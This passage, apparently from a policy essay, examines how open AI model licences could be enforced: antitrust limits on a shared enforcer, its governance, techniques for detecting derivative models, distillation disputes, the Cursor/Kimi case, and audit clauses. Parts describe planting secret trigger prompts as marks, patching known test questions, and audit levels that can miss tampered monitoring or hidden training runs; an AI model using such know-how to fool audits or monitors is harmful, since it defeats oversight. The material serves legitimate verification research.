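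Model weights, like dress designs in 1941, may not be protected by copyright. Developers who agreed to deny their models to anyone the enforcer condemned would be acting much as the Guild did. If all participants stopped publishing after a drastic violation, as Vendrov and Kozak suggest, they would run some of the same risk.

The Guild's boycott, however, protected its members' own sales, whereas a ban on harassment protects strangers. US courts have also become less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling a member. A court should usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, unless the group has market power or controls something that rivals need to compete. A small pool of open models would probably pass this test, but one that included most of the leading models might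 not.

### When rival developers pool enforcement

The safest way to enforce a licence under competition law is an ordinary lawsuit. US antitrust law generally does not punish people for suing unless the case is a sham, meaning that it has no reasonable basis and the plaintiff is using it to hurt a competitor. If the enforcer sues the web company for breaking CompVis' licence, a judge decides the outcome. If the enforcer instead tells forty other developers to cut the company off, they are acting together against one business without a court's decision. The remedy for breaking one developer's licence should therefore normally be limited to that developer's models.

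The enforcer should handle only licence terms that protect the public, and should refuse to enforce bans on using a developer's model output to train rival models. One developer can usually impose such a ban on its own, but if several leading developers used a common body to enforce theirs, they would seem to be agreeing to keep newcomers out. Henderson and Lemley also think courts are least likely to enforce restrictions of this kind.

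Certification can unintentionally exclude newcomers. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, records the concern that compulsory certification before release would favour established companies, which can more easily afford it. That concern was about government rules, but a licence that required an expensive yearly certificate from every user could have the same effect. Charging small licensees less, or exempting them until someone complains, would reduce the problem.

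The enforcer would also learn which companies use which models, and how much they use them. Rival developers would find this information valuable, and sharing it could help them coordinate prices. Case files should stay with the enforcer's staff, and developers should see only what concerns their own licence.

The enforcer needs exclusive rights to sue for infringement in the United States, which is harder to reconcile with competition law. A pool raises fewer competition concerns when its rights are not exclusive. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat the music collecting societies' blanket licences as automatically illegal, partly because a broadcaster could still get a licence directly from a composer. If an AI pool held exclusive rights, its customers could not go directly to developers in the same way. Developers might grant the enforcer exclusive rights over the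 free public version of a model and keep the right to sell other licences themselves. US copyright law lets owners divide up their rights, but after *Righthaven* a court might decide that the enforcer's share was too limited to give it standing.

Government approval wouldn't necessarily protect an enforcer run by AI developers from antitrust law. North Carolina's state dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board was not exempt from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it.

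EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In its guidelines, the Commission looks more favourably on standards that anyone can help write, that nobody has to adopt, and that are accessible on fair terms. An AI pool could follow these guidelines by admitting any developer who accepts its rules and leaving members free to release other models under other licences. It would be sensible for the pool to ask competition authorities for their views before it launches.

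### Removing the enforcer

The simplest check on a bad enforcer is for developers to take their rights back, which the three-year grants suggested earlier would allow. But a large developer that could leave at any moment could threaten to do so unless the enforcer dropped a case against its best customer. Developers should therefore have to give long notice, and the enforcer should keep the right to finish cases it has already begun. If the grants expired in different years, no single renewal date would put the whole enforcer at risk.

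People other than developers also have an interest in who runs the enforcer. When Richard Stallman returned to the FSF's board in 2021, two years after resigning over his public comments, many free-software developers objected and the software company Red Hat stopped funding the organisation, but he stayed on the board. Developers who used the GPL had no vote, even though the FSF controls the text of their licence. An AI enforcer's constitution should say who can dismiss a director and on what grounds, such as dishonesty, a hidden conflict of interest or persistent failure to act. Dismissal should need votes from more than one of the groups on the board, so that developers could not remove a director just for being strict.

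The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board illustrates the difficulty of making an enforcer both independent and accountable. Congress had protected its members from dismissal except for serious misconduct. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that this insulated them too much from the president's control, and the US securities regulator has been able to dismiss them at will ever since. That rule applies to bodies that exercise government power and wouldn't bind a private enforcer. But a private enforcer would face the same dilemma, because anyone who can easily dismiss its board can also pressure it.

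If the enforcer were a US charity, the state attorney general could investigate it and ask a court to remove directors who abused their position. But attorneys general oversee thousands of charities and usually step in only when something has gone badly wrong. The enforcer would need more regular outside review, which back checks could also provide. Each year, reviewers the enforcer did not choose could take a random sample of its files and decide whether they would have reached the same result.

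The sample should include complaints that the enforcer decided not to pursue. A company that wrongly loses a case will protest and can appeal, but if the enforcer ignores a powerful licensee, only the victims are likely to notice, and they may never learn why it didn't act.

Developers should also decide in advance what happens to their rights if the enforcer fails or closes. Without a named successor, the rights might end up with the enforcer's creditors. A commercial enforcer that bought them cheaply could then operate like a patent troll.

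### Changing the licence terms

Licences need updating as technology changes, and somebody must have the power to update them. The FSF lets developers release a work under a particular version of its licence "or any later version", so whoever receives the work can choose to follow a newer version. Developers who do this have to trust the FSF, because they cannot know what future versions will allow. Linus Torvalds did not take that risk with Linux, which stays under version 2 of the GPL.

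Wikipedia shows how much power such a clause can give. Its contributors had published their articles under the FSF's documentation licence, which was awkward for a website, and had allowed the use of later versions. In 2008, at the request of Wikipedia's foundation, the FSF issued a new version that let wikis switch to a Creative Commons licence for a limited time. About three quarters of the contributors who voted supported the switch, and about a tenth opposed it. The FSF and the voters changed the terms on millions of articles without asking each author. Most people thought the result was an improvement, but a bad change could have been made in the same way.

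This mechanism is dangerous for behavioural-use restrictions because users can choose between the old version and the new one. A new version can therefore free everyone from a restriction, but it cannot impose one on users who don't want it. If a captured enforcer issued a new version without the ban on harassment, the ban would in effect disappear from every model released under an "or any later version" clause.

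The enforcer should therefore need each developer's consent before it loosens the terms on a model that is already public. It could tighten terms more freely, but only for new releases, since people who have already accepted a licence are entitled to rely on it. In either case, it should publish a draft, invite comments and explain its final choice. It should do the same for guidance on what existing terms mean, because freely reinterpreting a term such as "harassment" can have much the same effect as rewriting the licence.

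## Detecting who uses a licensed model

An enforcer has to find out who is using the model before it can use its rights. Anyone can download most open weights without giving a name, and few companies say which model their product runs on. The cheapest first step is to check what developers declare about their own models. Complaints and test purchases cost more, and technical comparisons between models need specialists.

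### Labels on model-sharing sites

On Hugging Face, a developer can name the base model that a new model comes from and give the new model a licence label. Both entries are voluntary, and nobody verifies them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.9 million models named a base model. Developers trained some of the others from scratch, so those have no base model to name, but a developer who did build on another model can also leave the field blank.

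A model's description can sometimes identify its parent without the official base-model entry. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) ignored that entry for 2,055 derivative models and listed the other models named in each description. The list included the true parent in 54.3% of cases. Developers who want to hide a model's origin would presumably name its parent less often.

If the studio in the earlier example names Stable Diffusion as its base model but labels its own version MIT, a simple program can detect that the use restrictions are gone. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such a program would find many similar cases. Three are by the same research group, whose latest is *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). The fourth, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), looked at the step from one model to another.

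| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | 320,065 links from a model to its derivative | The licence changed in 15% of links, mostly to looser terms |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links from a model to an application | The licences conflicted in 35.5% of links |
| Jewitt and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing* | 2,104 links from a properly documented model to an application | The application kept the model's copyright notice in 5.75% of links |
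| Jewitt and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label* | 87,639 chains from dataset to model to application, with a licence at every stage | AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application |

Restrictive terms disappear much more often than permissive ones. In *Don't Trust the Label*, permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every type of licence with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts its use, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence had dropped those restrictions. Even among the 4,077 permissively labelled models in *Permissive-Washing*, 95.8% lacked the full licence text.

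A missing label doesn't prove a breach. The researchers found applications by searching public code for commands that load a model, but an application that fetches the model from Hugging Face may never distribute the weights itself. Its developer might also have applied the MIT licence only to their own code. The conflict rate also depends on which licence compatibility rules are used. It fell from 35.5% to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Union's rules in their 2025 study, largely because those rules leave out licences written for AI. None of the four studies covers commercial products whose code is private.

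The labels are still an easy source of leads, and many of the conflicts look like carelessness. In the 2025 study, choosing a different licence would have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Licensors can also create better records by requiring people to identify themselves and accept the terms before downloading, as Meta does with Llama. This identifies the first recipient, but not the people who get copies from them.

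### Complaints and informants

The colleague in the humiliating pictures may know which website made them but is unlikely to know which model the site uses. An employee of the web company could identify the model. The BSA's rewards suggest that paying informants brings in such reports, though it can also attract false ones. A useful complaint form would have fields for the product's name, the date, a copy of the output and the reason for suspecting a particular model.

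Technically skilled outsiders have exposed several hidden derivatives, even without an enforcer to report them to. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes how people showed in 2024 that a project called Llama3-V had copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025, an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group compared how widely the weights varied in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the allegation, the analysis disappeared from the website hosting it, and no neutral party could repeat it.

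An enforcer could be that neutral party. It should treat complaints only as a reason to investigate, because a rival may want to damage a competitor and an honest informant may be wrong. Complaints also give a skewed picture of where violations occur, since a popular product has thousands of curious users while a surveillance system inside one company may have none.

### Test purchases

An enforcer can test an online service by opening an ordinary account, much as the Software Freedom Conservancy tested Vizio by buying a television. The enforcer could check whether customers of the web company's site must agree to Stable Diffusion's list of banned uses. If the list is missing and the site runs on Stable Diffusion, the company has probably failed to pass on the restrictions.

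The enforcer can also use the account to look for technical traces, such as a model's name in an error message or in the data the site sends to the browser. A name is good evidence but not conclusive, because a programmer might have left it there after switching to another model. The enforcer can save the site's outputs for the tests described below.

A company can replace the model behind a website overnight, so the enforcer needs to record the time of each test and, ideally, have a second person repeat it. Some services forbid automated queries or attempts to work out how they operate. The enforcer should read those terms before testing, since breaching them would be embarrassing and might lead to a counterclaim.

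### Comparing weights

A provenance test checks whether one model derives from another. Most of the recent work concerns language models, so the error rates below may not apply to image models like Stable Diffusion.

The most reliable tests compare the weights of the licensed model with those of the suspected copy, which requires access to both. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units. If two models started from different random numbers, there is no reason for the 50th unit of one to resemble the 50th unit of the other. Fine-tuning changes the units only slightly and leaves them in the same positions, so each unit in a fine-tuned copy still resembles its counterpart in the original.

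The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best match overall. It then calculates the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. The correlation is close to one if units tend to pair with units in the same position, such as the 50th with the 50th, and close to zero if the models are unrelated. A formula turns the correlation into a p-value, which is the probability that two separately trained models would match at least this well by chance.

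Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, even though one model had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens (pieces of words). The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold, so at a threshold of 1% the test should flag about 1% of unrelated pairs. A second version of the test also works on models with different architectures, but without the same mathematical guarantee.

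Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares model weights quickly enough for screening. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes, so one computer could check 10,000 models in two weeks. It found the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These results are encouraging, but 107 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%.

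A match shows that two models are related but not necessarily which came first. Both might descend from a third model. The tool sometimes can't identify which version of a base model a derivative came from, which matters when a developer has released different versions under different licences. The enforcer may need release dates or company records to determine a model's origin.

### Comparing answers

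The web company's weights are on its own computers, so an outsider can only send requests and study the replies. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They send the same random, unfinished bits of text to the suspect model and its possible parent, and count how often both choose the same next token. They then compare the suspect in the same way with control models that are not its parents.

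Suppose the suspect model's output matches the possible parent's on 45% of the prompts, but matches no control model's on more than 30%. If a statistical test shows that the gap is too large to be due to chance, the tester concludes that the suspect is a derivative. In trials on more than 600 models, the test identified 80 to 90% of the real derivatives, and 90 to 95% of its positive findings were correct.

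The second figure would be much lower in real screening, because 383 of the 531 models in the larger of the two trials were derivatives, leaving few unrelated models to cause false alarms. The models were also small, with at most four billion weights.

Developers who record the order of their training texts can use a stronger test. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that language models remember texts from late in training slightly better than texts from the beginning, and that fine-tuned copies inherit this pattern. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the original training data. If texts used later in training tend to get higher probabilities, the suspect model is probably a derivative. Developers normally shuffle their training texts, so an unrelated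 model should show no such trend, even if it was trained on the same texts.

The statistic is again a rank correlation, and the tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested. The test requires the order in which the developer used its training data and the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to words. Many services don't show those probabilities, but a tester can estimate them from repeated queries.

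Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can work from published text alone, such as a social media account's posts. A few hundred tokens are enough if the developer retrains the last part of its model several times for comparison. Without that retraining, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

There is less evidence on the largest commercial models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with itself and got a similarity score of 0.943, while three unrelated models scored about 0.50. This shows that the method can match a model to itself, which is easier than recognising a derivative.

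### Marks planted before release

A developer can also prepare for detection by training a model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt, or to memorise a random string. With only the secret and an ordinary account on the suspect service, a tester can then count how many of the planted replies come back. Some services instead add watermarks to text as they generate it, but these don't help when a licensee runs the weights with its own software.

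False alarms should be extremely rare, because an unrelated model has about one chance in a billion of matching a random string of 30 binary digits by chance. It is harder to estimate how often the test would miss a real derivative. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, found no earlier work that had systematically studied how easily these marks can be removed or set standard measures for comparing them. Marks can be weakened, so a product with no detectable mark may still derive from the licensed model.

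The developer has to share the secret with the enforcer, and using it in a public lawsuit may reveal it to everyone, so it would be sensible to plant several marks and use them one at a time. Marks also don't help with models that are already public, such as the original Stable Diffusion.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose an enforcer screens 10,000 models, of which 100 are undeclared derivatives of a licensed model. Its test catches 95% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the other models. It will flag 95 derivatives and 99 of the 9,900 other models. More than half of the flags will be false because the other models outnumber the derivatives 99 to 1.

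The enforcer could run a second test with the same error rates on the 194 flagged models. If the two tests' errors are independent, about 90 derivatives and one non-derivative would still be flagged.

In practice, different tests often give the same wrong results. Two medical models may give similar answers because they were trained on similar textbooks, so any test that compares answers could wrongly flag one as a derivative of the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the 99 models that aren't derivatives, about 50 would remain alongside the 90 derivatives.

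The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. Comparing weights works well because similar training data doesn't make two models start from the same random numbers. The training-order test is a good alternative when the weights are secret. If neither is possible, the enforcer might look for an informant's document or a model name in the site's data, or ask the company.

Tests with exact p-values also allow a much stricter threshold than 1%. If the enforcer flags only models with a p-value below one in a million, it should expect about 0.01 false alarms among 9,900 innocent models. Zhu and colleagues' related pairs had p-values well below that threshold. False alarms are therefore a much more serious problem for the test that Nikolić and colleagues propose than for comparisons of weights.

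Checking a model against more possible parents increases the chance of a false match. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool has 37 base models in its database. If each comparison had a 1% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, a model derived from none of them would have about a 31% chance of matching at least one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method that keeps the overall rate of false attributions below a chosen level when there are several candidates.

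Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, and they designed theirs to give no verdict in doubtful cases. An enforcer should be at least as careful, since its accusations could drive away a company's customers. It should ask for an explanation before it names anyone publicly.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. The new model can learn many of the original's abilities without containing any of its weights, so comparing the two models' weights does not reveal the connection. Zhu and colleagues' test treats a distilled model as independent. Stable Diffusion's licence, however, counts a model trained to imitate Stable Diffusion as a derivative, so the licence covers cases that the best tests cannot detect.

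Similar answers are weak evidence that a developer deliberately trained a new model on the original model's outputs. The internet is full of AI-written text, and a developer who collects web pages for training will pick up some of it without intending to copy anyone. The best evidence is usually in the records of whoever ran the original model, which might show one customer sending millions of systematic questions.

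In September 2026, three US security agencies made accusations of this kind against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint cybersecurity advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, violating the US developers' terms of use. The companies had allegedly hidden their activity by spreading requests over many providers, sharing subscriptions and using resellers that conceal customers' identities.

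*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the US accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. Anthropic separately blamed seven China-based labs for campaigns against Claude. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

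The US developers ran their own models, so they could examine their customers' requests. But a company that distils an open model can run it on its own computers, where the licensor has no records. An enforcer will probably never find out about the distillation unless an informant comes forward or a court orders the company to disclose its training data, so it should not promise developers that it can police distillation.

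### Cursor and Kimi

Moonshot AI, one of the companies the US agencies accused, was the licensor in a dispute earlier that year. In March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes a popular programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement described Cursor's own training but did not mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's open model, Kimi K2.5.

Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer called Fynn noticed an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in the data Cursor's service returned, and posted it on X. Moonshot's staff then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that they found it identical to Kimi's and publicly questioned one of Cursor's founders about the licence and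 payment.

Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5", as Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) notes. Cursor announced in late 2025 that its revenue exceeded $1 billion a year, well over the revenue threshold.

Cursor soon confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). This did not settle the licence question, because the display clause has no exception for products with a lot of extra training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that the announcement should have mentioned Kimi.

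Moonshot's official account then said that Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, which hosts models. If that agreement replaced the public licence, Cursor may not have had to display the name. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the agreement.

Identifying the model took little effort, and the conclusion was correct. The identifier was strong evidence, but the matching tokenizer was weaker, since developers sometimes reuse a tokenizer without the rest of the model. Cursor's admission then confirmed that it had used the model. But Moonshot's own staff had publicly challenged a use that their company later said it had authorised. An enforcer acting for many developers could easily make the same mistake, so it should ask the licensor about private agreements before it contacts anyone else.

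### When a host stands in between

Fireworks AI and similar hosts run open models on their own computers and sell access to other businesses. The licensor may know that the host offers its model but not which products use it. The host knows who pays for access but may have promised to keep its customers' names confidential.

The web company might have bought its access through an aggregator, which lets customers reach many hosts through one account. The US agencies say that some aggregators automatically hide information about the user, so the host might know only the aggregator's name. The enforcer would then have to question both the host and the aggregator to identify the web company whose customers made the humiliating pictures.

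Stable Diffusion's licence doesn't require a host to tell anyone who its customers are. A new licence could require hosts to record which business customers use each licensed model, and to tell the enforcer whether a particular product used it on a particular date. Answering that question would reveal much less than handing over a full customer list. Aggregators would need to accept the same duty, because otherwise the host's records would show the aggregator but not its customers.

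Customers can also upload their own fine-tuned models to a host under any name. The host may not know where a model came from, but it has the weights and could run the comparison that outsiders can't. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reduces a model to a file of about 1.5 megabytes, which the host could send to the enforcer without handing over the model. Hosts would have little reason to do this for free, and some customers would object.

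A display clause like Kimi's is simpler, because anyone who uses a product can see whether the name is there. Extending the clause to smaller products, perhaps by requiring a line on the website's information page, would give the enforcer many more leads at almost no cost. It would not expose a company that deliberately hides its model. But once other evidence had identified the model, a test purchase could show that the required name was missing.

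## Checking whether a licensee keeps the terms

Once the enforcer knows that the web company runs Stable Diffusion, it still has to find out what the company and its customers do with the model. How hard that is depends largely on the wording of the licence. A verifier can confirm in minutes that the company's terms of service contain the list of banned uses, but may not be able to tell from a picture whether the customer made it to harass someone.

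### Which clauses a verifier can check

Commercial licences tend to contain more clauses that can be checked than the RAIL licences do. Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes the FLUX image models, licenses some of them to businesses that want to run them on their own machines. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, last revised in August 2026, require these businesses to filter out unlawful content, report how much they use the model and delete it when the licence ends. The table sorts clauses from several licences by the kind of evidence that would show a breach.

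| Kind of evidence | Clause | What a verifier would do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Stable Diffusion: bind users to the use restrictions | Read the company's terms of service |
| Documents | Llama 3: get separate permission above 700 million monthly users | Ask for the user count and compare it with published figures |
| Documents | FLUX: report usage, such as the number of images | Compare the reports with billing and server records |
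| Testing | FLUX: filter unlawful content, or review outputs before release | Try to get banned pictures past the safeguards |
| Testing | FLUX: do not resell access to the model through a programming interface | Try to buy such access |
| Purpose or judgement | Stable Diffusion: do not harass others | Find out who made the picture, of whom and why |
| Purpose or judgement | Gemma: do not generate content that may harm individuals | Decide what counts as harm, then look at the context |

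Some clauses belong in more than one group. Stable Diffusion's licence bans fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Company documents may show that an employee approves every decision, but it takes judgement to tell whether the employee considers each case or just clicks "approve". Under the FLUX filtering clause, a company whose filter fails the test can reply that its staff review every picture before release, and the verifier then has to check that too.

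Companies that try to obey these licences also struggle with clauses about purpose. In its *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, the Korean company SK Telecom considers whether someone may use Stable Diffusion to make profile photos of people who don't exist, and answers that it "depends on the purpose". The same photo could be used for a character in a game or for a fake account.

### The dispute over Open RAIL-M's wording

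The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, criticises a sentence in the licence that tells people to "require" their users to comply with the restrictions. The sentence doesn't clearly say that users must "agree" to them, the word lawyers expect in a contract. Mitchell also doesn't know whether "require" means that the web company must warn a customer who harasses someone, threaten to sue or actually sue. A verifier who found that the company had ignored fifty complaints could not be sure that it had broken this term.

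Mitchell outlines a stronger licence that would require companies to enforce the restrictions against their own users and report suspected violations to upstream developers. It would also let people harmed by abuse enforce the restrictions themselves. The duty to report would be fairly easy to check, because a verifier could compare the complaints a company received with the reports it sent.

Kate Downing, another lawyer who writes about open licensing, objected in 2023 that vagueness "would likely make some of these restrictions unenforceable in a court of law". Mitchell (2023), in *Vague No Ops*, answered that contract law has no such rule. Courts strike down vague criminal laws partly because those laws bind people who never agreed to them. A court can void a whole contract, leaving the user with no licence, if it is so unclear that the parties may never have made a deal, but courts rarely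 do this. Normally they use dictionaries and context to work out what an unclear term means. If everything else fails, they can choose the meaning that is less favourable to whoever drafted the term.

Mitchell adds that large companies take vague terms seriously. The programmer Douglas Crockford released software under a licence that required people to use it for good, not evil. By Crockford's account, IBM repeatedly asked him to waive this condition.

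Mitchell is probably right about the law, so the ban on harassment has some value. But IBM has lawyers and a reputation to protect, unlike most people who make humiliating pictures of a colleague. A verifier also needs to know what to look for before starting to check, and a court settles the meaning of a term only at the end of a lawsuit.

The licence's drafters don't seem to have answered either lawyer directly. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* advises a licensor to contact the violator first, since the breach may be a mistake, then to ask the platform that hosts the model to take it down, and to treat lawsuits as the exception. This is sensible advice when someone publishes a model without the restrictions, because everyone can see the problem, but it doesn't help a licensor find out what happened on a private website.

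Drafters have removed at least one unclear term. Stable Diffusion's licence tells users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. Some people feared this meant paying for every upgrade, even to a worse model, so a later licence, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the requirement. McDuff and colleagues, who include founders of the RAIL project, hope that a new standard from the engineering association IEEE will make clauses more consistent, and that public complaint sites will reveal violations.

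### Rewriting the ban on harassment

AI developers' safety frameworks, in which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI explain how they will manage severe risks, also contain loosely worded promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside reviewer could check them. Someone first turns each promise into an objective and lists specific measures, called controls, that serve it. For example, if the objective is to keep a model's safety analysis accurate after release, one control might be that two named employees monitor it. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls and records a yes or no for each.

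The same method works for a licence. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". For a company that lets the public make pictures, the licence could add these duties:

- Refuse an uploaded photograph of a person unless the customer confirms that the person has agreed.
- Put a complaint form on every page that displays pictures.
- Within 48 hours of a complaint from someone shown in a picture, take the picture down and stop the customer from making more pictures of that person.
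- Keep every complaint, with a record of the response, for twelve months.

A verifier can check these terms without deciding whether a picture is harassment or satire. They can try to upload a photograph without giving the confirmation, look for the form, and compare the dates of complaints and responses in a random sample. The licence could set a pass mark, such as a response within 48 hours to 95 out of 100 complaints.

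These duties are easier to test than the original ban, but they don't cover the same conduct. A politician could use the complaint form to remove a fair cartoon. A customer could describe the colleague in words instead of uploading a photograph, then share the resulting picture in a private chat where the colleague never sees it. The licence should therefore keep the general ban for customers and add the specific duties for companies.

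Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its rules, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the rules are good enough. The enforcer would need both. If the web company passed every check while complaints of harassment kept rising, the duties would need changing.

### What an audit clause must contain

A verifier can read public terms and open an ordinary account without anyone's permission, but needs a contractual right to see a licensee's internal records. The FLUX terms let Black Forest Labs demand usage figures or make the customer install software that reports them. The company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) impose the same duties outside the EU. Neither document gives the company a right to inspect a customer's systems, though both form part of a wider agreement that may include one.

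An audit clause should first state what triggers an audit. Large licensees could be audited every year, and again after a serious incident or a complaint backed by evidence, such as a saved picture and the date. If any complaint were enough, a competitor could keep the web company under permanent audit.

The scope should cover every product that uses the licensed model or a derivative of it. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies run many versions of their systems, including some made for particular customers, so a favourable finding about the main product can mislead people about the rest. The web company, for example, might filter its public site well but sell an unfiltered version to one advertising agency.

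The clause must also require the company to keep records, so that inspectors have something to check. For each picture, the company could store the request, the output, the time, the model version, the filter's decision and a code number for the customer. The records are sensitive, and European data protection law does not allow companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. Ninety days might be enough for ordinary records, with a longer period for those connected to a complaint.

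Confidentiality rules make it easier for a company to agree to all this. The verifier could work at the company's office or on a laptop that the company monitors, and see code numbers instead of customers' names unless a record appears to show a breach. Brundage and colleagues also suggest "clean teams", a practice from company mergers in which the people who see confidential information take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Information could still leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, though auditors were not necessarily to blame.

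The clause should specify who pays for an audit. Many commercial software licences make the customer pay only if the audit reveals a large underpayment, often more than 5%. An AI licence could similarly charge a small licensee only if the audit found a serious breach. The common pool described earlier would pay the verifier whatever the audit found.

Finally, a company that refuses access must face consequences. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without good reason, with a fair process for settling disagreements. A licence could give the company 14 days to comply or take its objection to an independent mediator. After that, refusal would itself be a breach, so the enforcer would not have to prove the misuse it was trying to investigate. Some objections will be reasonable. A hospital, for example, cannot hand over patients'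 files, but it may be able to provide redacted ones.

### What each kind of access can establish

Researchers disagreed in 2024 about how much access an AI auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the auditor can send requests to the system and see its answers. Black-box tests are easy to repeat and show how the actual system behaves.

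*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need white-box access, which lets them study and retrain the model itself, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the company's own test results. A tester with only black-box access can try just a tiny fraction of all possible requests and cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. At the time, companies that let outsiders evaluate their leading private models mostly offered black-box access and little else.

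Licence checks have the opposite problem. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and study its weights, so the enforcer already has white-box access to the original model. But it lacks the web company's logs, filter settings and complaints, which are outside-the-box information.

A check can most easily start with documents such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes, which show who is responsible for complaints and what the company has promised to do. Homewood and colleagues note that these high-level documents pose little security risk but give limited assurance about what the company actually does. Internal reports and support tickets are better evidence because they record particular events.

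Queries show how the service responded to one account on one day. They are good evidence about a filter, especially if the verifier uses ordinary accounts that the company cannot recognise, but they don't reveal what other customers do. As the Center for Democracy and Technology told the NTIA, pre-release tests may also miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings.

Of the four kinds of access, internal access gives the most direct evidence of what customers made. The verifier can read logs, compare the live filter settings with the documented ones and interview staff, who often reveal habits that nobody has written down. But Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who expect a review may censor themselves or move awkward conversations to channels that leave no record.

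On a site visit, the verifier can watch an employee handle a complaint from beginning to end. If the visit is unannounced, the licensee has less chance to rehearse. But even a thorough inspection of one office cannot rule out another server elsewhere.

### Assurance levels

Two reviews can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. They designed the levels for audits of companies that build the most advanced models.

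| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries and limited internal information | Obvious gaps in policies, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; sampled logs, internal documents and interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
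| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and constant monitoring | Most concealment | Tampered monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

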